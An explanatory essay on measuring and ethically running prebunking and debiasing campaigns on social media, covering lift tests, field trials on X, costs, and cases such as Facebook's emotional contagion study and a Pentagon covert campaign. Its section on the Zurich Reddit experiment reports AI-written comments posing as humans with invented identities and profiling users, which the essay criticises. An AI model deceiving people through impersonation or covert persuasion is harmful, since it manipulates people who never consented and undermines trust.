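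Burtch and colleagues compared audience characteristics in 181,890 tests of one ad against another. In 22 per cent of these comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 "lift tests", which compare an ad with no ad, the figure was 0.16 per cent. For a lift test, Meta randomly assigns people to a test or control group, then runs the auction as usual for both. When the ad wins the auction for someone in the control group, Meta shows the runner-up instead. The software still favours certain people, but does so equally in both groups.

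Researchers disagree about whether anyone can compare two ads fairly. Braun and Schwartz say advertisers can't switch off the targeting. Burtch and colleagues found no clear imbalance between the audiences when both ads had the same budget, target audience and placement, were set to reach as many people as possible, and appeared about once per person. But only 20 of the advertisers' tests they examined met these conditions, and four of the study's five researchers work for Meta. An outside organiser can check only whether the audiences match on age and gender. A lift test is therefore safer for a debiasing campaign, and it measures whether the message works at all, which is the more urgent question.

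### What a brand lift poll measures

Most large prebunking campaigns have relied on Brand Lift, a tool that Google built for advertisers. According to Google's *About Brand Lift*, the company shows survey questions before YouTube videos to people who saw an ad and to people who were eligible to see it but didn't. A prebunking campaign asks which manipulation technique a headline uses, whereas a soft-drink company might ask whether people remember its brand. The tool is free, but advertisers must spend a minimum amount on ads and can get access only through a Google representative.

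Google reports the difference between the groups in several ways. If 40 per cent of the control group and 42 per cent of viewers answer correctly, the absolute lift is two percentage points. The relative lift is 5 per cent, because two is 5 per cent of 40. The "headroom" lift is 3.3 per cent, because two is 3.3 per cent of the 60 points by which the control group could have improved.

The choice between absolute and relative lift affects any claim about how many people a campaign helped. Moonshot multiplied lift by viewers to get its total of 1.5 million people, which is valid only if the lift is absolute. It describes lift as "the percentage difference in correct responses", which could mean either. If the lift was relative and 40 per cent of the control group answered correctly, the total would be about 600,000.

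Moonshot also compared the poll with its later survey experiment. It divided the survey's effects by six, because earlier research had found that effects shrink about sixfold outside the laboratory, and got 1.61 per cent, close to the poll's 1.53. The match depends heavily on the divisor, since dividing by four would have given 2.4 per cent. Still, campaign planners would be wise to expect a similar drop in effect.

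Single polls are also too small to detect the effects that campaigns usually have. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) analysed 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram ads about COVID-19 vaccines. Meta limits the number of survey responses to avoid annoying users, and the average experiment had 1,861 responses. That was enough to reliably detect a change of about six percentage points, but the average effect was 0.55 percentage points.

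Only 99 of the experiments had statistically significant results at the 10 per cent level, and about 82 would have had them by chance if none of the ads had worked. At the stricter 5 per cent level, 70 were significant, compared with about 41 expected by chance. An organisation that expanded its campaign after one encouraging poll could easily have been acting on a chance result. The average effect became clear only when Athey and colleagues pooled all the experiments, which they could do because most of the campaigns had asked standard questions.

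### Two field studies on X

A poll can't show whether people share different things after seeing an ad. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports two attempts to find out, made on Twitter (now X) in 2021 and 2022.

The researchers began with 4,963 users who had posted at least one tweet that contributors to Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, had classed as misinformation. They then collected these users' recent followers and removed likely bots, protected accounts and accounts with 100 or fewer followers, which left 967,640 accounts. The paper describes the holders of these accounts as having shared misinformation, but the method shows only that they followed someone who had.

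The researchers divided accounts into two groups and bought ads for both. One group was meant to see a 30-second video about emotional manipulation, and the other a video about how children learn. Each group had 100,000 accounts in the first study and 323,993 in the second. The ads cost $15,562.72 in total. The researchers expected the first group to post less angry and fearful material and fewer links to unreliable news sites.

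Neither change appeared. In the first study, unreliable sites accounted for about 0.47 per cent of the tweets with links in both groups. In the second, the few significant hourly differences in emotional language went in the wrong direction. The researchers made 576 such comparisons, so they would have expected five or six to be significant by chance. A survey ad shown more than 320,000 times after the first study produced only 68 usable responses.

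#### How 5 per cent becomes 0.4 per cent

Few of the people in the study could have seen the video. Twitter used "fuzzy matching" to protect users' privacy, so only about 30 per cent of the people it targeted were on the researchers' lists. The other 70 per cent were users it had matched to those lists. The ads appeared 245,863 times, or about once for every four accounts in the sample. The researchers multiplied 25 per cent by 30 per cent and estimated that at most 7.5 per cent of the sample had seen a video, but they couldn't tell which people had.

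Even that may be too high, because one person can account for several showings and many people scroll past. Counting video views instead of showings gives about 3.6 per cent for the group assigned to the prebunking video in the second study.

Suppose the video made viewers share 5 per cent fewer unreliable links. If 7.5 per cent of the group saw it, the whole group would share about 0.4 per cent fewer (0.075 × 5). The control group in the first study posted 39,361 unreliable links, so the expected reduction would be about 150. Chance alone could easily make the two groups' totals differ by 200 or 300. The actual variation due to chance is probably larger, since some people post many such links.

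When few people in a group see a message, a trial needs a much larger sample to detect its effect, because the number of people required rises with the square of the dilution. If 7.5 per cent of the group sees the message, the average effect is about 13 times smaller than if everyone saw it, and the trial needs about 178 times as many people. In the accuracy-prompt trials on Twitter, about 60 per cent of the assigned group saw an ad, so by the same calculation the required sample is less than three times as large.

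Fuzzy matching may also have shown the prebunking video to people in the control group, which would shrink the difference further.

#### Which hours to count

The researchers also had to decide how long to watch for an effect. They used a "difference-in-differences" analysis, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group assigned to the video. If angry retweets fell from 20 to 17 per cent in the video group and from 20 to 19 per cent in the control group, the estimated effect would be a fall of two points. To show how much the choice of period matters, they ran the analysis on retweets for several periods around the start of the second campaign:

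| Period compared | Result |
|---|---|
| All available data | Significant differences for most emotions |
| 24 or 12 hours before and after | Significant but inconsistent changes in some emotions, none in anger, fear or disgust |
| 6 or 3 hours before and after | A different set of significant results, some in the opposite direction |
| 1 hour before and after | Almost no differences |

A researcher who chose the analysis period after seeing the results could have reported that the video worked, backfired or did nothing. A second statistical method, applied to data from the whole study, showed no effect on anger, fear or sadness. When the researchers adjusted this method to be more like the first analysis, the results suggested that the video had slightly increased angry and sad retweets.

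They regard the significant results as noise, partly because the video's effect should have weakened within 48 hours, although Maertens and colleagues found that a similar video's effect lasted a month. The stronger reason is that so few people could have seen the video. To avoid the problem, before a campaign starts, researchers should register how long they expect its effect to last.

These studies are weak evidence that prebunking fails to change sharing, because most people in the prebunking group never received it, and they are no better evidence that it works. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues blame the platform rather than the video, which some of them had helped to develop. That is fair, but they still have no field evidence that the video changes what people share. They had planned another study with different ad settings, but in February 2023 the remaining money disappeared overnight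 from their Twitter advertising account.

A platform could solve much of the dilution problem by recording which people in the control group would have seen the ad. Researchers could then compare them with the people who saw it and leave out everyone else. Advertising researchers call this method "ghost ads". Only the company that runs the ad auction has these records.

### What a changed decision costs

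Ads look very cheap when organisers count views. Van der Linden and colleagues paid $8.25 per thousand showings of their Instagram ad. Combined with the viewing figures in their *Campaign data appendix for "Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds"* (2026), that price gives the first four rows of this table:

| Result | Cost of each |
|---|---|
| One showing of the Instagram ad | 0.8 cents |
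| One person who watched at least half | 16 cents |
| One more viewer who could name the technique, if the ad caused the whole 21-point gap | 76 cents |
| One more viewer who could name the technique, if the ad caused five points of the gap | $3.24 |
| One more favourable survey answer about vaccines (Athey and colleagues) | $3.41 |

The Instagram figures exclude the cost of making the ad and running the poll. Most people who watched half of the ad missed the ending. Instagram recorded 41,784 plays that got three-quarters of the way through and only 128 that reached the end. The format or the way Instagram counts plays may partly explain such a sudden drop, but an organiser should still put the lesson near the beginning.

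Changing what people do costs more than changing their survey answers. Athey and colleagues estimate that the ads cost $5.68 per additional vaccination, based on how closely survey answers matched vaccination rates across American counties. The estimate assumes that people whose answers changed because of an ad would get vaccinated at the rate the county figures imply. The ads mostly helped people learn how to get a vaccine, and had no significant average effect on whether people said they were willing to get one.

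Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues list several conditions that must hold before a lesson can change what a person shares. The person must be someone who shares false content by mistake, be open to the lesson, and take it in. They must then come across false content that they would otherwise have shared, while they still remember the lesson.

Suppose an ad reaches a million people once each, at a cost of $8,250. Of these people, 50,000 sometimes share false stories, and 10,000 of those do so by mistake. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 learn the lesson, and 500 of them soon see a false story they would otherwise have shared. If the lesson stops one in five of them from sharing it, the ad changes 100 decisions, at $82.50 each. These numbers are invented, but an ad that costs less than a cent per view can be an expensive way to change behaviour.

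*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports an experiment that used ads on X to ask followers of health-misinformation accounts to follow another account. So few did that the researchers concluded the method was not cost-effective at scale.

### Repeating the message

PSG Consulting's *Countering Disinformation 2026 Strategies*, a guide for campaigners, recommends long-term planning and repeated "booster shots". Maertens and colleagues' experiments support boosters, but organisers may struggle to test them in a live campaign. Google says its Brand Lift tool does not create a control group when a campaign targets people who have already viewed the ad, so an organiser who shows a second video to viewers of the first can't use the tool to find out whether the second helped. It would be better to assign people at the start to receive both videos, only the first, or neither, if the platform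 allows it.

Repetition can also bore people. If the first showing changes ten people in a thousand, the second changes four and the third changes one, then changing a person with the third showing costs ten times as much as with the first. The effect didn't fade in the Twitter accuracy-prompt trials, but these kept changing the video and didn't compare this with showing one video repeatedly, so it is unclear how much the variety helped. Campaigners could find out by randomly varying how often people see a message and whether it changes.

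#### Whether small effects grow

Supporters of these campaigns hope that small effects will spread through social networks. Suppose each share of a false story leads to an average of *R* further shares. Preventing one share then prevents 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, or 1/(1 − *R*), shares in total. That is two shares if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. But the followers of the person who didn't share the story may see it from someone else and share it anyway, which would remove most of the benefit.

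*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a model in which every Twitter user receives prebunking. Retweets fall by an average of 1.6 per user over a month, which the paper calls modest. The model assumes that the effect of the YouTube videos carries over to Twitter, lasts the whole month, and reduces sharing as much as it reduces susceptibility to misinformation. The field evidence doesn't support such favourable assumptions, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

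The spread of an ad's effects through networks also makes a trial harder to interpret. If people who see the ad share fewer false stories, their friends in the control group see fewer of them, and the difference between the groups understates the benefit. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same group, but only if they know who is connected to whom.

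### The few people who see most of it

A campaign can reach millions of people and still miss most exposure to false content. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) review evidence that a small minority accounts for most of this exposure. Around the 2016 American election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. Between 2016 and 2019, less than 1 per cent of Americans consumed 85 per cent of vaccine-sceptical content.

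If exposure were distributed as it was on Twitter, cutting it by an eighth among the most exposed 1 per cent of users would reduce total exposure by 10 per cent. A campaign aimed at the other 99 per cent would have to halve their exposure to achieve the same reduction. But people in the top 1 per cent often seek the material out, and Budak and colleagues describe them as strongly motivated. They may not be interested in a lesson about manipulation, and if they skip it, a platform that selects for willing viewers will show it to other people instead.

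Even so, targeting people who have recently shared misinformation could save a lot of money. If an ad had the effect measured in the Facebook accuracy-prompt trial, and each person saw it once at the Instagram ad's price, preventing one person from sharing misinformation in the first hour would cost about $14 with targeting and $215 without.

To find this minority, organisers need to know what people read. Public records of likes and shares are easy to collect, but most people read without sharing. Budak and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which fake news sites received 7.0 per cent of clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5 per cent of clicks in representative data. They want platforms to give researchers data on what people see, and to take responsibility for the heaviest exposure.

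There is still a case for reaching everyone. Most of the evidence on concentration is based on visits to unreliable websites, so it leaves out misleading stories in ordinary newspapers, such as the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that such subtler material can affect attitudes more than outright falsehoods do. Confirmation bias and overconfidence also affect people outside a small fringe, so a campaign against them would have more reason to address the whole public.

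### Testing on open platforms

Outside researchers usually can't change a commercial platform's feed, see what its users saw, or find out how the software selected it. Companies sometimes work with academics, but the companies choose the academics and the questions. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, propose using networks whose parts outsiders can rebuild. Their main example is Bluesky, a social network that runs on a shared set of technical rules called the AT Protocol. Independent developers can build their own apps for reading Bluesky, feeds that select and rank posts, and moderation services.

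For a prebunking trial, researchers could offer a news feed and randomly assign subscribers to a version with or without short lessons. The team on X had to guess who had received the treatment, but these researchers' own software would record which posts and lessons it sent to each person. They could then follow what subscribers posted publicly over a period chosen in advance. Condom-Tibau and colleagues provide a design for such experiments but no results from a debiasing campaign. They cite early work by others that changed Bluesky apps or feeds, including a test of ways to reduce emotional manipulation.

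These trials would rely on volunteers who choose an experimental feed and may do much of their reading in another feed that the researchers don't control. A record that the software sent a lesson doesn't prove that anyone read it. Bluesky's users may also differ from Facebook's, so a lesson that worked on Bluesky would still need a lift test on a larger platform.

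## Keeping debiasing from becoming manipulation

A health ministry that can choose an audience, repeat a message and measure the effect has the tools a propagandist needs. A debiasing programme therefore needs a justification that a propagandist couldn't also use.

Philosophers call this "epistemic paternalism". Alvin Goldman coined the term in 1991 for cases in which someone who controls communication substitutes their own judgment for the audience's to improve the audience's beliefs (as defined in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*). A judge does this when keeping a defendant's criminal record from the jury in case jurors read too much into it. Joshi (2025) points out in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that the judge breaks an ordinary rule of good thinking, which is to use all the relevant evidence.

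In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people can't rely on themselves to improve their own judgment, so others may interfere with their inquiries for their benefit without their consent. Secretly changing people's feeds is paternalistic in this sense, but offering a course they can sign up for isn't, because the organisers ask first.

### The case for permission

An argument that a debiasing programme is permissible needs four premises:

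1. The errors harm people.
2. People would want the errors corrected.
3. The method works through reasons, or a way of directing attention, that people endorse.
4. The sponsor can identify errors without favouring its own views.

Many errors do little harm. A football fan who thinks his team plays more fairly than its rivals doesn't need the government to correct him. The psychologists' consensus statement on health found that misinformation has large effects on beliefs but only small ones on intentions. A sponsor can answer this objection by targeting errors known to do harm, such as misreading the risks of a medicine. It can also point to harm to others, since a man who shares a fake cure endangers his followers. But that is a different argument, because it doesn't depend on what the man himself would want, and it supports stopping the post more than improving his judgment.

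Because of the bias blind spot, many people would decline help, and a sponsor who overrides them has only its own assurance that they would be grateful later. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that people who overrate their own judgment are poor judges of whether they need help. But then any refusal can count as further evidence of bias. His view is more convincing for an example in Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, where a health department makes doctors use prediction models so that they don't overestimate their own diagnostic skill. Those mistakes harm patients, and doctors expect professional rules. Ordinary users don't accept a similar rule by opening an app to look at photographs, and a sponsor can usually just ask them whether they want help.

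Nudges have most difficulty with the premise about reasons. Banerjee and colleagues start from a standard philosophical account, in which a person acts intentionally when the cause of the behaviour is something they accept as a reason for it. Employees in Save More Tomorrow save more partly because the deductions start later, but it would be odd for them to give the delay as their reason for saving. Similarly, a social media user's reason for not sharing a post can be that they realised it might be false, but not that the button took three seconds longer.

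The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, replies that some design is unavoidable, and that a nudge should leave people better off by their own standards. Every feed does have to put something first, but that doesn't require hiding from users how it is chosen. Banerjee and colleagues suggest two repairs, either convincing the person that the influence is a good reason for the behaviour or replacing it with one that is. An accuracy prompt comes close to meeting this standard, because most people say they care about accuracy when they share.

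Neutrality is the hardest premise to defend. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig list nudging's dependence on benevolent designers among its common criticisms. Joshi adds that even a benevolent sponsor can distort people's reasoning, because a person's beliefs support one another in complicated ways and a correction in one place can cause errors elsewhere. To avoid this, the sponsor would have to know far more about people's other beliefs than it usually can.

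One reply is to correct people only by standards the sponsor doesn't control, such as arithmetic or the rules of probability. Another is to limit the sponsor's power. Goldman thought the legitimacy of such interference depended on who controlled it, how far it reached and what rights citizens kept. By that test, a ministry that buys an ad people can skip has less to justify than a platform that reorders everything its users read.

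### Three test cases

Suppose a government wants to build a nuclear power station. It runs an excellent campaign about people's tendency to exaggerate dramatic risks, but says nothing about their tendency to underestimate the cost of large projects. In this invented example, residents judge the station by subtracting its cost and risk from its benefit:

| | Benefit | Cost | Accident risk | Net value |
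|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1 |
| What residents believe at first | 10 | 4 | 9 | −3 |
| After the lesson on risk | 10 | 4 | 3 | +3 |

Residents initially misjudged both the accident risk and the costs, but they correctly concluded that the station isn't worth building. The campaign corrected only the error about accident risk, which led them to the wrong conclusion. Every sentence in the campaign could be true, and a trial would show that residents had become better at judging accident risk. The government manipulated them by choosing which error to correct. Teaching them about costs as well would have brought them back to −1.

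A neutral accuracy prompt shown only to people who have shared low-quality sources raises a different difficulty. If one party's supporters share more from such sources, they will see more of the prompts. That isn't automatically unfair, any more than it is unfair for speed cameras to catch more young men. The useful comparison is between people who behaved alike. Here is another invented example, with 100,000 supporters of each party:

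| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared unreliable sources | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Prompted correctly | 4,500 (90%) | 13,500 (90%) |
| Prompted by mistake | 950 (1%) | 850 (1%) |
| Total prompted | 5,450 | 14,350 |

Party B's supporters receive 2.6 times as many prompts as Party A's, but the rule treats similar people alike. If 5 per cent of Party B's blameless supporters received prompts by mistake, and only 1 per cent of Party A's, Party B's supporters would have a real grievance.

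The list of sources therefore matters more than the wording of the prompt. The first field test of accuracy prompts recruited only people who had shared links to right-wing sites, and the Canadian one chose people by their protest hashtags, so both samples had a political lean. A platform could avoid this by prompting everyone, but the Facebook trial suggests this would cost far more for each person it stopped from sharing misinformation.

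Prompts can also favour one side in the sources they offer. In *The Algorithmic Management of Misinformation That Protects Liberty*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2023) proposes that platforms show other sources to anyone about to share misinformation, without labelling anything false. He warns that if those sources all came from one political side, the prompts could gradually bias users towards it. His proposal would also use a person's data to choose sources they are likely to trust. That might make the prompts more effective, but it would make the selection harder for anyone outside the company to check.

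In the third case, a platform moves angry posts down a woman's feed without telling her, because it believes this will help her judge her opponents fairly. She might approve if she knew, but because she doesn't, she can't object when a true report of police violence moves down along with the insults. The same software could also move angry posts up, as it did for some volunteers in the X experiment on partisan hostility. The platform may reply that its existing ranking is also secret and serves advertisers. That is a good argument for disclosing how the existing ranking works, but it doesn't justify keeping this change secret too.

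### Whether boosts escape the objections

Banerjee and colleagues argue that people have to know what a boost is for, because it works only if they cooperate. This largely answers the objection that nudges bypass people's reasons, and it makes their consent easier to see.

Teaching a skill does not by itself make a campaign neutral, because the sponsor still decides which skill to teach and which examples to use. If every example of scapegoating in a video came from one party, viewers would learn a real skill along with the idea that only one party does it. The YouTube inoculation videos avoid this problem by using fictional examples. The choice and timing of the skill can also serve the sponsor. For example, a government could teach citizens to spot emotional language just before its opponents published photographs of a famine, to make citizens distrust the photographs.

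The way a boost is delivered can also make it more like a nudge. A 20-second ad that viewers can't skip takes away their first chance to refuse. And a poorly taught skill can do harm that the learner never agreed to, as with the warning about the failing dam.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The nearest real case to the silently reordered feed is from January 2012, when Facebook spent one week altering the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Its software hid a proportion of friends' posts containing positive words in some feeds and negative words in others. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out on a given viewing, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

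Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, found that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the reverse effect. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. The study measured word choice, which doesn't necessarily reflect how people felt, and it didn't test biased judgment.

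The experiment drew strong criticism even though its effect was tiny. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly complained that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics. Cornell University's review board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook had no obligation to follow the rules for publicly funded research, but that its methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

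*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) analysed 2,790 comments on news articles about the study. Some people were shocked that Facebook experimented on its users at all, and others by its power over what they saw. A third group mocked anyone who was surprised, and a fourth saw nothing to worry about. Commenters rarely acknowledged any benefit from the research, although one of its aims was to check whether Facebook made people unhappy. Many wanted to know whether Facebook had changed their own feeds but had no way to find out. In a poll of *Guardian* readers, 84 per cent said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66 per cent were considering closing their accounts. Readers who answer such a poll are probably angrier than most users, and some who considered closing their accounts may have kept them.

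*Untangling research and practice* argues that people were upset because of a wider unease about what companies do with data, and that the debate about review boards and consent forms missed this. It calls for ethical standards that apply to a company's everyday practice as well as its research. Otherwise a platform could avoid scrutiny by changing feeds without publishing the results.

### The Pentagon's campaign against a Chinese vaccine

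From spring 2020 into 2021, the US military ran a secret campaign in the Philippines to discredit Chinese medical aid. A Reuters investigation, republished by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. The accounts posed as Filipinos and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first COVID-19 vaccine available in the country. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military used other fake accounts to suggest that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islam might forbid them.

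The military was partly responding to Chinese officials, who had suggested without evidence that an American brought the virus to Wuhan. But it was not trying to make anyone's judgment more accurate. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one senior officer told Reuters.

The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers between them. Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts, or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. An earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary, so the campaign's effect can't be inferred from the low vaccination rate in June 2021, when only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated.

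At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign while it was running, but a secret 2019 order allowed commanders to go ahead without diplomats' approval. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had spotted the fake accounts. The White House ordered an end to anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts about COVID-19 continued into that summer.

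After Reuters published its findings, the Philippine Senate opened an inquiry. In a document sent to the Philippine government, the Pentagon admitted "some missepts" and said that oversight had greatly improved since 2022, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). A defence official told Reuters that commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the countries they target. Yet Pentagon auditors also criticised the military's main contractor for failing to hide where the accounts came from, and in February 2024 the contractor won a $493 million contract to continue covert influence work.

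Exposing such a campaign can also damage honest ones. Health experts told Reuters that the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. When the public found out, the backlash harmed an unrelated polio campaign and led to attacks on health workers.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds in ordinary online debate on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view shifts can award a "delta" to the person who changed it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with AI-written comments from accounts that appeared human.

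*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their preliminary write-up, describes three versions of the AI. The first used only the post to write its reply. The second also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from their posting history. The third imitated comments that had won deltas before. Replies from the first version won deltas 17 per cent of the time, the second 18 per cent and the third 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for ordinary human replies.

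The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned posts among the three AI versions, but not between AI and human replies, and their system picked the best of 16 drafts each time. They also dropped more than half of the posts because users later deleted them. Users can award a delta for one good point, so it doesn't prove a lasting change of mind. The comparison between AI versions is more reliable. In that comparison, profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added only one percentage point, which could easily have been chance.

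The accounts also used invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions to the profiling AI falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

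Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used another AI model to classify 1,532 of the comments. It found that 43 per cent claimed an identity, 44 per cent used a vivid case in place of evidence of how common something was, and 24 per cent dismissed or suppressed contrary evidence. Bias training tries to reduce these habits. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the comments with human replies in the same threads, so it is unclear how unusual such habits were.

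The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. The moderators objected that nobody had asked them, and said they were happy to help researchers who did. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts, threatened legal action and called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

The university's ethics committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that the team never sought approval for its switch to personalised replies. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first argued that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit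 to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

### Does disclosure weaken an intervention?

The Zurich team said that revealing the AI "would have rendered the study unfeasible", and it probably would have changed how people replied. But researchers can ask for consent without revealing everything. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people agreed to take part and then talked to either a human or an AI without being told which. However, they knew they were in a study, which may have made them behave differently.

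Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this more directly for nudges in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*. People filled in a hypothetical form about the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. The form had a preselected answer, and the researchers told people about this either before they chose or afterwards, with a chance to change their minds. The default still influenced them. So a nudge can work even when people are told about it, but that doesn't prove they approve of it, since they may know about an influence and still fail to resist it.

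Secrecy doesn't guarantee a strong effect either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a trial in which a chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income over eight weeks, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The two differed in much more than secrecy, since the open conversation was entirely about basic income and took place in a survey experiment. The trial also measured persuasion rather than debiasing. Still, it gives a sponsor little reason to think that hiding its purpose is worth the risk of discovery.

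### Safeguards a sponsor can use

Disclosure should cover who is paying, what the message is for and how it works. "The health ministry paid for this ad, which teaches you to spot scapegoating" takes a few seconds to read. If a trial has to withhold some of this, the organisers can ask people beforehand whether they accept that, then tell them afterwards which group they were in. Facebook never told its users this. Everything disclosed also has to be true, so it would still be unacceptable for an account labelled "AI" to pose as a rape survivor. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that labelling accounts as AI isn't enough, and they suggest consulting communities and banning impersonation in forums meant for debate.

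People should be able to opt out without losing the service, using a button on the message or beside the altered feed. Their choice should last, so they don't have to refuse every week. The organiser should get separate permission before guessing someone's ethnicity or politics, because agreeing to see a lesson doesn't imply agreeing to be profiled. The organiser should also report how many people leave each group, since uneven losses would undermine the comparison between them and suggest that people disliked something.

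Publishing the materials lets outsiders see what a sponsor has left out. The archive should contain every ad, the rules for choosing its audience, and the results, including failures. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants platforms to release data on whether their prompts work and to let the public debate the prompts before they are used more widely. For the power station, the government would also publish its list of common errors about the project before choosing which to correct, so critics could ask why the error about costs was missing.

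Independent evaluators need the power to stop a programme as well as comment on it. Zurich's ethics committee gave sensible advice that the researchers could ignore, and the Pentagon overruled US diplomats. Evaluators should also have access to the raw data, freedom to publish without the sponsor's permission, and a budget the sponsor can't cut after a bad result. A platform that tests changes on its users should face the same review whether or not it plans to write a paper.

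Before launch, a sponsor can test whether a campaign treats political sides equally. It can swap the party names in each example and check whether reviewers from both sides still call it manipulative. A politically balanced panel can rate the sources used for targeting, and evaluators can compare how often blameless users on each side receive a prompt. After launch, evaluators should report the effect on each side separately, for both true and false posts, because a campaign that made only one party's supporters doubt accurate news could still look harmless on average.

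## Public acceptance and the authority to act

A campaign that treats both political sides equally and discloses its purpose can still fail if the public doesn't want it or the sponsor has no authority to run it. Most surveys on the subject cover restrictions on misinformation, or government nudges on matters such as health and the environment. None of the surveys described here measured whether people would accept training to reduce a cognitive bias.

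### What people say they will accept

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) reports a survey of 5,123 American adults from February and March 2025, in which 51 per cent wanted the government to act against false content on the internet, "even if it limits freedom of information". Late that year, Change Research (2026) asked 1,991 American adults whether the government should have a role in overseeing or regulating major social media platforms, and 32 per cent were in favour and 56 per cent opposed. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but Pew's question mentions a harm to prevent, while Change Research's mentions only a government power.

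Polls on Meta's decision in January 2025 to drop its American fact-checkers vary in the same way. *Americans Expect Social Media Content Moderation* (Amazeen, 2025) reports a Boston University poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted independent fact-checkers to verify posts and 48 per cent supported notes written by users. Issues & Insights (2025) asked 1,424 adults whether ending fact-checking would "positively impact free speech", and more agreed than disagreed. In CivicScience's *Meta's Content Policy Changes Draw Mixed Reaction*, 36 per cent supported Meta's changes and 32 per cent opposed them. These results don't contradict one another, because someone could want fact-checkers and still think speech is freer without them.

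Democrats are more favourable than Republicans on every measure in this table:

| | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should restrict false information (Pew Research Center) | 51% | 58% | 43% |
| Technology companies should restrict false information (Pew Research Center) | 60% | 73% | 47% |
| Platforms may remove false claims about public health (Amazeen) | 72% | 85% | 61% |
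| Independent fact-checkers should verify posts (Amazeen) | 63% | 73% | 55% |

The gap also depends on who is in power. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, 70 per cent of Democrats wanted the government to restrict false information. By early 2025, under Donald Trump, the figure had fallen to 58 per cent, while Republican support had risen from 39 to 43 per cent. Calvert (2025), in *Declining Support for Policing Online Falsities Buttresses an Executive Order*, takes the overall decline as modest support for leaving falsehoods alone. But most Americans still wanted technology companies to act, and Democrats may have trusted the new government less. A better survey would ask people whether they would accept a programme run by the other party.

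#### Fairness and friction

*Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2026) reports a survey of 1,010 American social media users about ten measures against misinformation. The researchers told a random half that the government would run or require the measures, and the other half that platforms would run them. Labels on false posts, notices to people who had posted misinformation, fact-checks of ads, and media-literacy education were relatively popular. Removing or demoting posts was less popular, and permanent bans were unpopular even though many participants thought they would work.

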